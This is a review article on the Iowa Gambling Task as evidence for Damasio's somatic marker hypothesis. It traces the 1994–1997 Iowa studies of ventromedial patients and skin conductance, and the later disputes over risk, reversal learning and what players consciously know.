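# The Iowa Gambling Task as evidence for somatic markers, and the disputes over it

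## The card game and the skin conductance experiments, 1994 to 1997

The Iowa Gambling Task is a card game that psychologists use to measure how well people decide when they cannot calculate the consequences of their choices in advance. The player draws cards from four decks, wins or loses play money, and has to learn by trial which decks pay in the long run. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Steven Anderson introduced it in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994) as a test for patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients reason normally in the clinic but make disastrous decisions outside it. The task is named after the University of Iowa, where the four researchers worked.

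Over the next three years the Iowa group, joined by Daniel Tranel on the 1996 and 1997 papers, measured people's sweating as they played the game. They argued that emotional signals, which Antonio Damasio calls somatic markers, help people choose well even before they know which choices are good. Other researchers later disputed each part of this evidence.

### Patients who pass the tests

Bechara and colleagues present a patient known as E.V.R. as typical. He has a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when the examiner changes it. He makes no errors in judging how recently or how often something occurred. His working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is intact on every test the group had given him. He is not impulsive, and when an examiner describes a social problem or an ethical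 dilemma, he solves it about as well as healthy people do. Yet in his own life he often makes decisions against his best interest and does not learn from the results.

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes the same pattern in other patients. Before their brain damage they may have been intelligent, creative and successful. Afterwards they have trouble planning a working day or the years ahead, and they pick unsuitable friends, partners and activities. Their choices lose them money and social standing and hurt their families. Damasio argues that a lack of knowledge, intelligence, language, basic attention or basic working memory cannot explain this, because the patients perform normally on tests of these.

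Before the card game, no laboratory test detected the defect, so nobody could measure it or compare explanations of it under controlled conditions.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

The patients also expressed and felt little emotion in situations that would ordinarily arouse it. Damasio reasoned that this loss of emotion might be a cause of their bad decisions, and worked back from there to what emotion must contribute in a healthy brain.

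In Damasio's theory, a somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that experience has linked to an option and that marks that option as good or bad. "Somatic" comes from the Greek for body, and Damasio uses it broadly to include the muscles, internal organs and internal chemistry. The somatic marker hypothesis is his claim that such emotion-related signals, conscious or not, help people decide well under uncertainty.

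Suppose a shopkeeper once lost heavily on a deal with a friend. On Damasio's account, the facts of that episode are stored across much of the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex holds a link between that kind of situation and the emotion that went with it. When another friend proposes a deal, the shopkeeper recalls the relevant facts. At nearly the same time, the link becomes active and triggers the old emotional response through structures such as the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. The bodily pattern of that response then accompanies the thought of the deal and marks it as bad.

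The pattern can arise in two ways. In the "body loop", the body changes, for example when the heart speeds up or the palms sweat, and the brain's body-sensing areas register the change. In the "as-if body loop", other parts of the brain signal the body-sensing areas, which adopt the pattern they would have shown if the body had changed. Damasio thinks that the body loop came first in evolution and in individual development, and that adults possibly use the as-if loop more often. In the discussion printed with the paper, the neuroscientist Barry Everitt asked him whether altering the bodily changes in an experiment would alter people's gambling. Damasio answered that such alterations should have relatively little effect in the more usual mode, though he thought the matter needed further study. Sweating is therefore only a partial index of somatic markers, since a marker that runs through the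 as-if loop need not show on the skin.

Either route may end in a conscious feeling, which then works as an alarm or an incentive. It may also stay unconscious and bias the choice, for instance through the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. According to Damasio, markers of both kinds let a person quickly reject some options and endorse others, leaving fewer to weigh by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Without markers, all the options look much alike, and the person either reasons slowly and badly through too many of them or picks at random. Damasio presents markers as a complement to reasoning and rejects accounts that explain decisions by conditioning alone or by cognition alone.

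He also had anatomical grounds for placing the links where he did. The ventromedial region receives input, directly or indirectly, from all the senses and has connections in both directions with the amygdala. Judging from work on other primates, it was also the only known part of the frontal lobes that projects to the brain's central controls for the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate and sweating. None of this shows that markers influence decisions, so the Iowa group needed a situation in which they could observe the patients deciding badly.

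### Four decks and a loan of $2,000

The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks that look the same, labelled A to D. The experimenter tells the player to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. The player can switch decks at any time, but does not know beforehand what the decks pay or that the game will end after 100 cards.

Every card from deck A or B wins $100, and every card from deck C or D wins $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the experimenter announces only after the card is turned over. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 but incur $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250, which makes A and B the bad decks. Ten cards from C or D win $500 and incur $250 in penalties, a net gain of $250, which makes C and D the good decks.

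| Deck | Won in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net result | How the losses come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Five moderate losses |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | One loss of $1,250 |
| C | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Frequent small losses |
| D | $500 | $250 | +$250 | One loss of $250 |

Decks A and B thus produce the same net loss in the long run, and decks C and D produce the same net gain. Within each pair, the decks differ only in how often the losses come.

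The usual score is the number of cards a player takes from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. A good card gains $25 on average and a bad card loses $25, so multiplying the score by $25 gives the player's expected gain or loss. Someone who takes 60 good cards and 40 bad ones scores 20 and can expect to finish about $500 ahead.

Players cannot calculate each deck's net gain or loss as they play. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud while playing and to keep track of the penalties, and none could give these figures. Players have to rely on an estimate of which decks are risky. The researchers considered this the task's main resemblance to real-life decisions, especially personal and social ones, where nobody can calculate the outcome exactly.

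### The 1994 study

Forty-four healthy people played, 21 women and 23 men aged 20 to 79, as did E.V.R. and six similar patients. Nine more patients had damage elsewhere, in the occipital lobes, the temporal lobes, or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, important for working memory). These nine, several of whom had memory defects, were included to test whether any kind of brain damage would impair play.

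Healthy players tried all four decks and at first favored A and B, probably because those pay more per card. They then switched to C and D, returning to A and B only occasionally. Damasio says this switch became settled about halfway through the game. E.V.R. and patients like him began the same way and even drew several cards from the good decks, but then went back to A and B more and more often. They lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

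An analysis of variance compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For ventromedial patients against healthy players, it gave an F value of 74.8, far above the value of around 1 that chance alone would tend to produce. For patients with damage elsewhere against healthy players, the F value was 0.1, so those two groups played about equally well. Age, sex and education made no significant difference within any group.

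Bechara and colleagues chose the ventromedial patients from a registry, requiring both a lesion in that region and a documented history of abnormal decisions. The result therefore shows that the game detects the problem in people already known to have it, but not how often damage to this region produces it.

E.V.R. played just as badly when the group retested him after a month, again 24 hours after that, and again six months later. The other patients also kept playing badly, while five healthy people who repeated the game improved.

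The paper considers three explanations for why the patients kept choosing decks that lost money. They might be so sensitive to reward that the $100 wins outweighed everything else, they might be insensitive to punishment, or they might respond only to immediate outcomes, good or bad. To test these explanations, the group built a variant with the schedules reversed, so that the punishment was immediate and the reward was delayed and unpredictable. In this version, people who are too sensitive to reward should pursue the delayed rewards, and people who are insensitive to punishment should ignore the immediate penalties. The patients did neither, and immediate punishment influenced them more than delayed reward did.

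Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients have a "myopia" for the future, meaning that they do not respond to later consequences, good or bad. The patients' behaviour after a large loss in the original game fits this. Like healthy players, they avoided the deck that had just cost them money, but the patients returned to it after a few more cards. The argument depends mostly on the reversed game, however, and the 1994 paper gave no figures for its results, which were then unpublished. Damasio repeated the finding two years later and cited a conference abstract.

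Myopia describes the behaviour without explaining it, and the 1994 paper left two explanations open. The patients might picture the future consequences of a choice but fail to hold them in working memory long enough to reason about them, the kind of fault other researchers had linked to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Or the mental pictures might be stable but not be marked as good or bad, as the somatic marker hypothesis implies. According to the paper, preliminary physiological data favoured the second explanation or a combination of the two. Damasio still allowed for a combination in 1996, when he suggested that a lack of markers might itself weaken attention and working memory.

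### Sweating before the choice

The bodily measure was the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance. Sweat conducts electricity, and the autonomic nervous system controls the sweat glands, so electrodes on the skin can register arousal that the person may not notice. The measure does not show whether the arousal is pleasant or unpleasant.

The Iowa group had measured skin conductance in patients with ventromedial damage before. As Damasio recounts, they showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded to the disturbing pictures but hardly at all to the neutral ones. Patients with ventromedial damage did not respond to either kind. They did respond normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, which rules out a simple failure of the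 sweat response.

In 1996 Bechara, Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio recorded the skin conductance of seven ventromedial patients and twelve healthy controls during the card game. Responses in the seconds after a card were reactions to a win or a loss. The researchers used "anticipatory" for responses in the seconds before a card, while the player was considering which deck to take. Damasio says this earlier window lasted about four seconds; later descriptions usually put it at five.

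Both groups sweated after wins and after losses. As the controls gained experience of the decks, they also began to sweat before choosing a card, more strongly before choosing from a bad deck than from a good one. Their responses to the bad decks grew as the game went on. The patients never developed these anticipatory skin conductance responses.

The somatic marker hypothesis predicts this, but the finding is a correlation, and Damasio himself saw two possible explanations. The ventromedial cortex may trigger an automatic alarm that turns the player away from the bad decks. Or healthy players may work out early on that some decks are bad and sweat because they know it, in which case the sweating is a by-product of knowledge and need not guide their choices. Deciding between these explanations depends on what players knew and when. Damasio thought the second less plausible, partly on evolutionary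 grounds, since an automatic warning device would have been useful for survival long before card games existed. He also had new data from his laboratory, in which healthy players seemed to sweat before they had any notion of which decks were good.

### What players could say, card by card

The group published those data in *Science* as *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six ventromedial patients took part, according to a Seattle Times news report, *Study* (1997). They played the usual game while the experimenters recorded their skin conductance. After card 20, and then after every ten cards, the experimenters stopped the game to ask two open questions. According to Maia and McClelland's *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), the first was "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this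 game", and the second asked the players how they felt about the game.

The group used the answers to divide each person's game into periods. The first was a short stretch before any losses. In the pre-hunch period that followed, players said they had no idea what was going on. In the hunch period they said that they liked or disliked certain decks and guessed which were risky, without being sure. In the conceptual period they could say for certain which decks were good and which were bad, and explain why. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, a later summary of the experiment by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, places the average start of the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods at about cards 10, 50 and 80.

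All ten healthy players had a hunch by about card 50, and seven reached the conceptual period by about card 80. The other three never properly explained the game, but they still chose well and showed anticipatory sweating like the rest.

The group's bolder claim was about the period before card 50. It reported that healthy players were already starting to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, while they still said they knew nothing. It concluded that nonconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does. But in the original paper, neither the players' choices nor their sweating differed significantly between good and bad decks before the hunch period, as Maia and McClelland point out for the choices. The preference for the good decks was significant only from the hunch period on. The experiment therefore supports the paper's title if "knowing the strategy"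 means being able to explain it, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that people choose well before they have even a guess.

The patients showed the opposite mismatch between knowledge and choice. The Seattle Times reported that none of them ever expressed a hunch, and none produced anticipatory skin conductance responses. Some eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Bechara and colleagues took this to mean that knowing the facts is not enough to produce a good decision, and that an emotional signal has to help turn the knowledge into action. The observation does not depend on the doubtful pre-hunch data, and it is consistent with the case of E.V.R., who could solve a social problem an examiner gave him but mishandled his own. However, it comes from only some of six patients.

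## Whether the design of the decks explains the results: risk and reversal learning, 2002 to 2005

Besides losing money in the long run, the bad decks have larger wins and losses than the good ones, and at first they look like the better choice. Between 2002 and 2005 several researchers argued that these features could explain both why healthy players sweat and why ventromedial patients choose badly, without somatic markers.

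### Sweating before large stakes

In research on gambling, "risk" usually means the spread of the possible outcomes, whatever their average. After penalties, a card from deck B either wins $100 or loses $1,150, and a card from deck D either wins $50 or loses $200. Deck B is only $50 a card worse than deck D on average, but its standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is $375, compared with $75 for deck D. A player who sweats before taking a card from deck B might therefore be reacting to how large the next outcome could be, rather than to the fact that the deck loses money.

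Tomb, Hauser and colleagues (2002), in *Do somatic markers mediate decisions on the gambling task?*, tested this by moving the larger stakes to the good decks. Ten cards from a good deck won $2,250 and lost $1,500, while ten from a bad deck won $250 and lost $1,000 (Colombetti 2008, *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*). Healthy players still preferred the good decks, but they now sweated more before choosing from those decks than from the bad ones. Tomb's group concluded that anticipatory sweating reflects the card a player is about to turn over, while the long-term value of the decks guides the choice.

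Damasio and his colleagues replied the same year. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2005) summarises their reply. They argued that markers can be positive as well as negative, so strong sweating before a good deck may be a sign of attraction. Alternatively, the sweating may still be an unconscious warning about a possible large penalty, and players override this warning because they consciously judge the deck to be good overall.

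Both readings fit Damasio's theory, which had always included markers that work as incentives. But Dunn and colleagues point out that skin conductance is poor at distinguishing pleasant states from unpleasant ones. If sweating counts as an alarm before a bad deck and as an attraction before a good one, no pattern of sweating alone could contradict the hypothesis. They recommend adding other measures, such as heart rate and facial muscle activity.

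In the altered game, every card from a good deck paid $225 and every card from a bad deck paid $25, so players probably saw very soon which decks were better, as Colombetti notes. They could do well without resisting a tempting deck and would have had little need for a warning signal. The experiment therefore leaves open whether markers influence choices in the original game, but it does show that stronger sweating before the bad decks is not, by itself, evidence that the body has registered them as bad.

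Risk might also explain the choices themselves. Some people like large stakes, especially with play money, and brain damage might increase that taste. The evidence in ventromedial patients is mixed. In a 2003 experiment described by Dunn and colleagues, Sanfey's group used four decks that were equally profitable but differed in how much their payoffs varied. Healthy people avoided the most variable decks. Some ventromedial patients did too, but others, who tended to have damage reaching into the dorsolateral region, chose mostly from the variable decks. Studies in which people bet on where a token is hidden also conflict. Patients with large frontal lesions that included the ventromedial region made riskier bets in one study, but ventromedial patients in another bet less than healthy people. A general liking for risk is therefore unlikely to be what these patients have in common.

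### How deck B looks before and after its first loss

The order of the cards has turned out to matter more. Colombetti places the first $1,250 penalty in deck B at card 9. A player who keeps count of deck B would see this:

| Cards taken from deck B | Running total | Running average per card |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +$800 | +$100 |
| 9 | −$350 | −$39 |
| 10 | −$250 | −$25 |

The first eight cards of deck B pay $100 each, twice the most that any card from a good deck can pay, so preferring it at this stage is correct on the evidence so far. A player who samples the four decks evenly reaches the ninth card of deck B between the 33rd and 36th cards of the game. That card turns the deck's average negative, and the player has to give up a preference built by eight rewards in a row. The deck then pays $100 a card until the next penalty, and four of these cards bring its running total back above zero.

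Psychologists call this kind of adjustment reversal learning, which means changing one's choice after the option that used to be rewarded becomes the worse one. In a simple test, a person learns that one of two pictures earns points. The experimenter then switches the rewards without warning and counts how long the person keeps choosing the old picture. Clark and colleagues (2004), in *The neuropsychology of ventral prefrontal cortex*, trace interest in reversal learning to more than three decades of experiments in which rodents and monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex failed to adapt when the rewards changed. This part of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets, overlaps with the region damaged in the Iowa patients.

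Rolls and colleagues (1994) reported the same failure in people with frontal lobe damage. The patients took tests of reversal and of extinction, in which the rewarded stimulus stops bringing a reward. They kept touching the stimulus that had been rewarded before, and neither low IQ nor poor verbal memory accounted for this. Their test scores correlated highly with a questionnaire about disinhibited and socially inappropriate behaviour, and Rolls's group suggested that trouble in changing a response after bad results might contribute to the patients' problems in daily life. This made reversal learning a rival explanation for the behaviour that Damasio had set out to explain, as well as for performance on the gambling task.

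This result might not have applied to the Iowa patients, because the damage in Rolls's patients may have extended further to the side of the frontal lobes. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah answered this doubt in 2003 by testing people whose damage was confined to the ventromedial region. These patients learned normally which stimulus was rewarded, but had trouble when the rewards switched.

### The shuffled task

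Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested whether a failure of reversal causes bad play on the Iowa Gambling Task, which none of this earlier work had shown. They compared people with ventromedial damage, people with dorsolateral damage and healthy controls on the original game, and both patient groups played badly. They also used a version that moved losses in the bad decks, A and B, earlier, so that these decks no longer had an advantage in the opening trials and players had no early preference to unlearn.

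The ventromedial patients performed much like the controls on this shuffled version. The result counts against several explanations. The bad decks still paid $100 a card and lost money in the long run, so patients who could not resist large rewards, or who ignored punishment, should have kept choosing them. Maia and McClelland, discussing the result in 2005, argued that patients who lacked the somatic markers that warn of bad decks should have done the same. The patients could evidently learn from losses to avoid a deck, provided that they had not first learned to like it.

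The finding is about choices and doesn't explain the sweating. Markers could also still have a smaller role, since, as Maia and McClelland granted, a bodily signal might be what enables healthy people to drop an old preference. But Damasio claimed that markers help people decide under uncertainty in general, and the shuffled game still involves uncertainty.

A reversal deficit did not, by contrast, account for the dorsolateral patients' poor performance, and Fellows and Farah concluded that the two kinds of damage impair performance on the task for different reasons.

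### What the dorsolateral deficit means for working memory

The 1994 patients with dorsolateral and other damage had played normally, which helped the Iowa group argue that the game detects a defect separate from working memory. However, Dunn and colleagues report that in 1998 the group found that poor working memory tended to make play worse, although patients with normal working memory could also decide badly. Patients with right dorsolateral damage had impaired working memory and low-normal scores on the card game.

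By 2005 Bechara and colleagues in the Iowa group had written that they "entirely agree" that dorsolateral damage can impair play, because defects of working memory should impair it. They held only that dorsolateral patients play badly for different reasons than ventromedial patients do.

Experiments on healthy people do not settle how much working memory the game needs. In two studies, people who had to hold a string of digits in mind chose worse and stopped showing different anticipatory skin conductance responses to good and bad options, but both studies used a modified, harder game. Turnbull and colleagues had 75 healthy people play the original game in three groups, with some producing random numbers aloud as they played. All three groups learned at about the same rate, though there was a trend towards better play in the group with no second task.

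A low score therefore cannot show that a person lacks emotional signals, since a person who loses track of the penalties may get the same score. But patients such as E.V.R. fail despite intact working memory, so working memory alone is not enough to do well on the task. Damasio's theory never required markers and working memory to be independent, because one proposed role of markers is to determine which options get attention and working memory. Dunn and colleagues make this point in the theory's defence, but it also makes a working memory deficit hard to count as evidence for or against markers.

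### The objection to "myopia"

The Iowa group described the deficit as "myopia for the future". Maia and McClelland objected that no card in the game has a delayed consequence. The ninth card in deck B brings an immediate $1,250 penalty, and the eight earlier cards play no part in causing it.

Colombetti illustrates the objection with an imaginary player who cares only about the next card. This player uses past results to estimate what each deck's next card will bring. The estimates favour A and B at first, but once those decks have lost more than they have won, the estimates favour C and D and the player switches. A player who plans for the whole game does the same, because the deck with the best expected next card also has the best long-run average. So the game cannot show whether the patients are short-sighted, though they may well be.

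The Iowa group's main evidence for myopia came from a variant that reversed reward and punishment. Its good decks take $100 on every card and occasionally pay between $150 and $1,250. Its bad decks take $50 on every card and occasionally pay between $25 and $250. Patients again preferred the bad decks, and *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (2025) still presents this as the test that separated insensitivity to the future from the other explanations. But the same objection applies, because each gain is paid as soon as its card is drawn, so nothing is delayed. The variant may even require the same kind of learning as the original. A good deck that pays out in a single card of $1,250 looks like the worst deck until that card turns up, and a patient who cannot revise a first impression would keep avoiding it.

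Better tests of short-sightedness ask people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In another study from 2005, Fellows and Farah found that patients with ventromedial damage made these choices normally. The patients did have a shorter sense of their own future, but this was associated with apathy, not impulsiveness. However, in a study of 32 cocaine-dependent people, those who did worse on the Iowa Gambling Task also discounted delayed rewards more steeply. That correlation may not hold for people with brain damage. The ventromedial patients' normal choices are more direct evidence, and they count against myopia in its ordinary sense.

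The Iowa group cites a mathematical model by Julie Stout, according to which ventromedial patients base their choices more on the latest outcome than on everything they have experienced so far. This finding also fits the word badly, because a short memory for past results is different from indifference to future ones.

### The exchange of 2005

Maia and McClelland had proposed the reversal explanation in 2004, alongside their questionnaire study of what players know. Bechara and colleagues responded in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* the next year, and Maia and McClelland replied in the same issue.

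The Iowa group accepted that some ventromedial patients have trouble with reversal, especially those with damage towards the back of the orbital surface, but denied that this competes with their theory. They argued that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal, which is a somatic marker, to stop choosing an option that used to be rewarded. They added that the brain regions needed for reversal also process emotion.

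Maia and McClelland replied that the brain has a shorter route than one through the body. Besides its connections to the autonomic centres, the ventromedial cortex projects directly to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these projections impairs reversal learning, just as ventromedial damage does, and the activity of neurons there reflects the output of the ventromedial cortex. Rolls had argued that sending a signal out through the body and reading it back before acting would be slow and unreliable. If the direct connection guides the decision, bodily responses may accompany the decision without contributing to it.

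Much of this disagreement is about what "somatic" has to mean. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, himself calls this the key region for emotion, because it learns and represents how rewarding things are. So the critics accept that the signal is emotional but deny that it has to be a bodily state or a representation of one. The as-if body loop makes the difference harder to test, because it too stays inside the brain. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2009) lists damage to the striatum and damage to the amygdala among the kinds that impair play. The direct route predicts the effect of striatal damage, and Damasio's theory predicts the effect of amygdala damage.

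The Iowa group also pointed to the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which many ventromedial patients do very well, and took this success at following a changed rule as proof that they are capable of reversal learning. Maia and McClelland answered that card sorting requires a different kind of shift, in which a player who has been sorting by colour must start to attend to shape. In reversal, the same two stimuli stay relevant and only their values swap. Experiments had found that lateral prefrontal damage impairs the shift between colour and shape, while ventromedial damage impairs reversal. The critics' argument is stronger here, particularly since several studies had found that patients with ventromedial damage fail simple reversal tests.

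Two of the group's other arguments are harder to dismiss. Patients leave a bad deck for a while after a loss, which a person merely stuck on an old choice would not do. Some patients can also explain which decks are bad and still choose them, which a simple failure to learn the new values would not explain. Dunn and colleagues reply that Rolls's model has more than one output system, so a conscious one could register the change while another keeps driving the old choice. That may be right, but the reversal-learning account then has the same gap between knowledge and action that Damasio had proposed markers to fill.

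The group also asked why, if sweating follows from knowledge, patients who know which decks are bad do not sweat before choosing them. Maia and McClelland replied that the ventromedial region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and that a tumour or stroke usually destroys several. One area might control bodily responses and another might guide choices, so patients could lose both functions without either loss causing the other. Maia and McClelland had no direct evidence for this in the ventromedial cortex and relied on research on the amygdala, where one nucleus serves automatic responses and another serves learned actions.

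### Patients in whom the deficits come apart

If the anatomical answer is right, some patients should have one deficit without the other. *Impaired social response reversal. A case of 'acquired sociopathy'* describes a man, J.S., who became aggressive and callous after an injury to the right frontal region, including the orbitofrontal cortex. He had no trouble with reversal learning, but his autonomic responses and his recognition of emotional expressions were severely impaired. His case supports the critics' claim that the two functions are separable. It also supports Damasio on another point, because a failure of reversal cannot explain J.S.'s bad behaviour towards other people.

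A patient known as R.M.B. had nearly the opposite pattern. Naccache's group reported in 2005, in a study Dunn and colleagues discuss, that she played the card game badly after damage to the left medial frontal cortex, although her feelings and bodily responses to emotional pictures were normal. This is evidence against the view that patients fail the game because they have lost emotional responses in general. It is weaker evidence against somatic markers, because someone who reacts normally to a picture may not react normally to the thought of a losing deck. The case does not specifically support the reversal-learning explanation either.

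Group studies give reversal learning more support. In 2004 Hornak and colleagues tested people after frontal lobe surgery. Removing orbitofrontal tissue on both sides reliably impaired reversal, but removing dorsolateral tissue did not. This matches the division that Fellows and Farah drew from the card game. Turnbull and colleagues, however, found evidence against the reversal account in people with schizophrenia. Those with marked negative symptoms, such as apathy and flattened emotion, learned the original game normally but did no better than chance once the experimenters began to change which decks were good. If the original game were mainly a test of reversal, these players should have struggled with it too, unless their deficit was mild and showed only after repeated changes.

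The Iowa researchers and their collaborators later retested ventromedial patients to see whether they improve with practice. *Failure to learn from repeated mistakes* (Waters-Wood, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) reports that the patients were impaired every time, which fits the clinical impression that their decisions in daily life do not recover. The somatic marker hypothesis predicts this because the patients never regain the missing signal. A reversal deficit also predicts it if patients carry their old liking for decks A and B into each new game. Repeating the shuffled version would have distinguished the two explanations better than repeating the original.

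## What players know when they start to choose well, 2004 to 2025

In 1997 the Iowa group claimed that emotional signals guide players before they know which decks are good. The claim rests on how players answered two open questions. If the players knew more than they mentioned, they knew it earlier than the study concluded, and that knowledge might have caused both their good choices and their sweating. From 2004 on, other researchers tested for such knowledge with detailed questionnaires, bets and confidence ratings.

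### Why open questions miss knowledge

Psychologists who study implicit learning (learning without awareness of what one has learned) had already found that broad questions underestimate conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland give several reasons. People asked about "what is going on" may not recall every relevant memory. They may keep back ideas they still consider tentative, and how much they volunteer depends on their personality and interest in the task. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, adds that people may be too embarrassed to say something that could turn out to be false.

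Persaud recalls a 1911 case in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a patient with amnesia. Afterwards she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him, although she denied any memory of the prick. She remarked that "you never know who might have a pin in his hand" only after he kept asking her why she pulled away.

Repeating the questions probably makes players' answers even less informative. A player in the gambling task hears the same questions nine times, and Maia and McClelland had the impression that students who noticed this began giving short, easy answers to avoid prolonging the session.

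### A more detailed questionnaire

Maia and McClelland had 40 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University play the original game and assigned them at random to two groups of 20. One group answered the two questions from 1997, and the other answered a structured questionnaire at the same points in the game.

On the questionnaire, players rated each deck, explained the rating and estimated the deck's average net result. They then stated what the deck paid per card, how many cards in ten carried a loss and how large the average loss was. They also named the deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game. The ratings came first so that working out the figures would not influence them.

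Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The Iowa group counted every card from decks C and D as good, but early in the game decks A and B are usually ahead, and players have only their own experience to go by. The new definition counted a choice as advantageous if it came from one of the two decks with the highest average net result for that player so far. One player's first 20 cards show the difference:

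| Deck | Cards taken | Average net result per card |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +$50 |
| B | 11 | −$14 |
| C | 3 | +$33 |
| D | 3 | +$50 |

For her next card, the new definition made A and D the right decks, whereas the Iowa score would have rewarded C and D.

Players had level 0 knowledge if nothing they reported favoured one of their two best decks. At level 1, they preferred one of these decks but could not report outcomes that would justify the preference. At level 2, they could also report such outcomes. The levels correspond roughly to the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods described in 1997.

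To test for level 2, Maia and McClelland used the player's own estimate of the net result and also a "calculated net", which they worked out from the three more detailed answers:

calculated net = win per card − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who understood deck A would report a win of $100, five losses in ten cards and an average loss of $250. The calculated net is 100 − 0.5 × 250, or −$25 a card. For deck C, the right answers are $50, five losses and an average loss of $50, which gives 50 − 0.5 × 50, or +$25 a card.

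A player passed if the deck with the highest figure was one of the two that had paid best so far, even if the figures were inaccurate. The test is lenient, since someone who picked a deck at random would pass half the time.

### What the players knew

Most players passed every measure when they were first questioned, after card 20, and each time after that. Players passed more often than they chose well. Nearly all players who had just made an advantageous choice rated one of their best decks highest, and the great majority also gave figures that justified the choice. In a typical round of questioning, about two players passed only one of the two numerical measures, which Maia and McClelland attributed to noisy estimates from memory.

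Only two of the 20 players ever chose well and preferred the right deck while failing both numerical measures. One of them, player 41, took a second $1,250 loss from deck B on card 30 and then seems to have given up. He drew his last 70 cards almost equally from the four decks (17, 18, 16 and 19), so his good choices were probably luck.

The other, player 36, rated deck C highest after card 40, explaining that she hadn't lost much there, and she took 26 of her next 30 cards from it. But her estimates put deck B first for net result and deck A first for calculated net. She gave deck A a negative rating because of its large losses, while estimating that it gained $50 a card. Maia and McClelland suggest that she may not have understood what an average is, and they credit her with level 2 knowledge because of her spoken reasons. They used such reasons only for her, after the numerical tests had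 failed to show this knowledge, so it would be stricter to leave her at level 1. She would then be a single example of someone who chose well on a hunch.

The students who answered the 1997 questions produced much the same results as the Iowa players. Three raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment sorted the students' answers into the 1997 periods. Under the sorting rules closest to the Iowa group's, the students significantly favoured the good decks in the hunch and conceptual periods, but not before. Sixty per cent never reached the conceptual period, compared with 30% in Iowa. So the students did not have unusual insight into the game, and on the 1997 questions they appeared, if anything, less knowledgeable than the Iowa players.

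The sorting was also sensitive to the criteria used. The raters often saw players form a correct hunch and later abandon it, a case the 1997 paper does not discuss. The share of students who never reached the conceptual period ranged from 25% to 77%, depending on how Maia and McClelland treated these reversals and whether they required players to understand both good decks or only one.

*Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Zapata, Comay and colleagues, 2025) reports that three later studies, which used more specific questions, also found that most healthy players already knew something when they began to choose well.

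### Whether the questionnaire taught the players

Estimating the losses in each deck nine times may teach players things they would not otherwise learn, which should improve their play. The students who filled in the questionnaire took an average of 63.55 good cards, by the Iowa definition, and those who answered the open questions took 58.6. The difference was not significant (P = 0.28), but its confidence interval runs from about 4 fewer good cards to 14 more, so a comparison of this size could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Only the questionnaire group chose well more often on the card immediately after each round of questions. Maia and McClelland accept that the questions influenced that choice but found no sign that the effect lasted.

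In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that the questionnaire changed how people played. The students who filled it in took significantly fewer cards from deck B than from deck D, while those who answered the open questions did not. But when Chiu and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference for any deck.

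Part of the objection does not apply to the result at card 20, because no player had seen the questionnaire before then. The questions could still have prompted players to work out, on the spot, something they had not thought about while choosing. Maia and McClelland themselves suggest that players may produce their figures only when asked, by recalling a few cards from each deck. The experiment therefore shows that players could consciously recall enough to justify their choices, but not that they had this information in mind when they chose.

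Maia and McClelland argued that reportable knowledge was sufficient to explain good play without appealing to unconscious markers. They did not claim to have shown that this knowledge caused the choices. Their results also fit a model in which one store of memories feeds both choices and reports, and even the Iowa group's own model, in which choices and conscious knowledge come from partly separate mechanisms.

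In a commentary published the same month, *Is knowing always feeling?*, Sanfey and Cohen (2004) also read the findings as a challenge to the necessity of the somatic marker hypothesis, not to its viability. They thought the study's main contribution was a higher standard of evidence for claims about unconscious influence. They added that few researchers would deny that emotion affects decisions. The open questions were how much it affects them, which decisions it affects, and how far it does so outside awareness.

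### The exchange of 2005 on knowledge

In their reply, Bechara and colleagues conceded that the new results undermine the traditional way of identifying implicit knowledge, which is to ask people what they know. But they denied that this harms the somatic marker hypothesis. They argued that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, and that a person can have one with or without knowing the facts of the game. They also distinguished awareness of a marker, such as a gut feeling about a deck, from awareness of what the deck pays.

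This is a fair account of the hypothesis, since Damasio had allowed for conscious markers from the start. But the reply understates how much it concedes of the 1997 paper's argument, because if players already know which decks are good when they start to choose well, nothing shows that unconscious biases guide them first.

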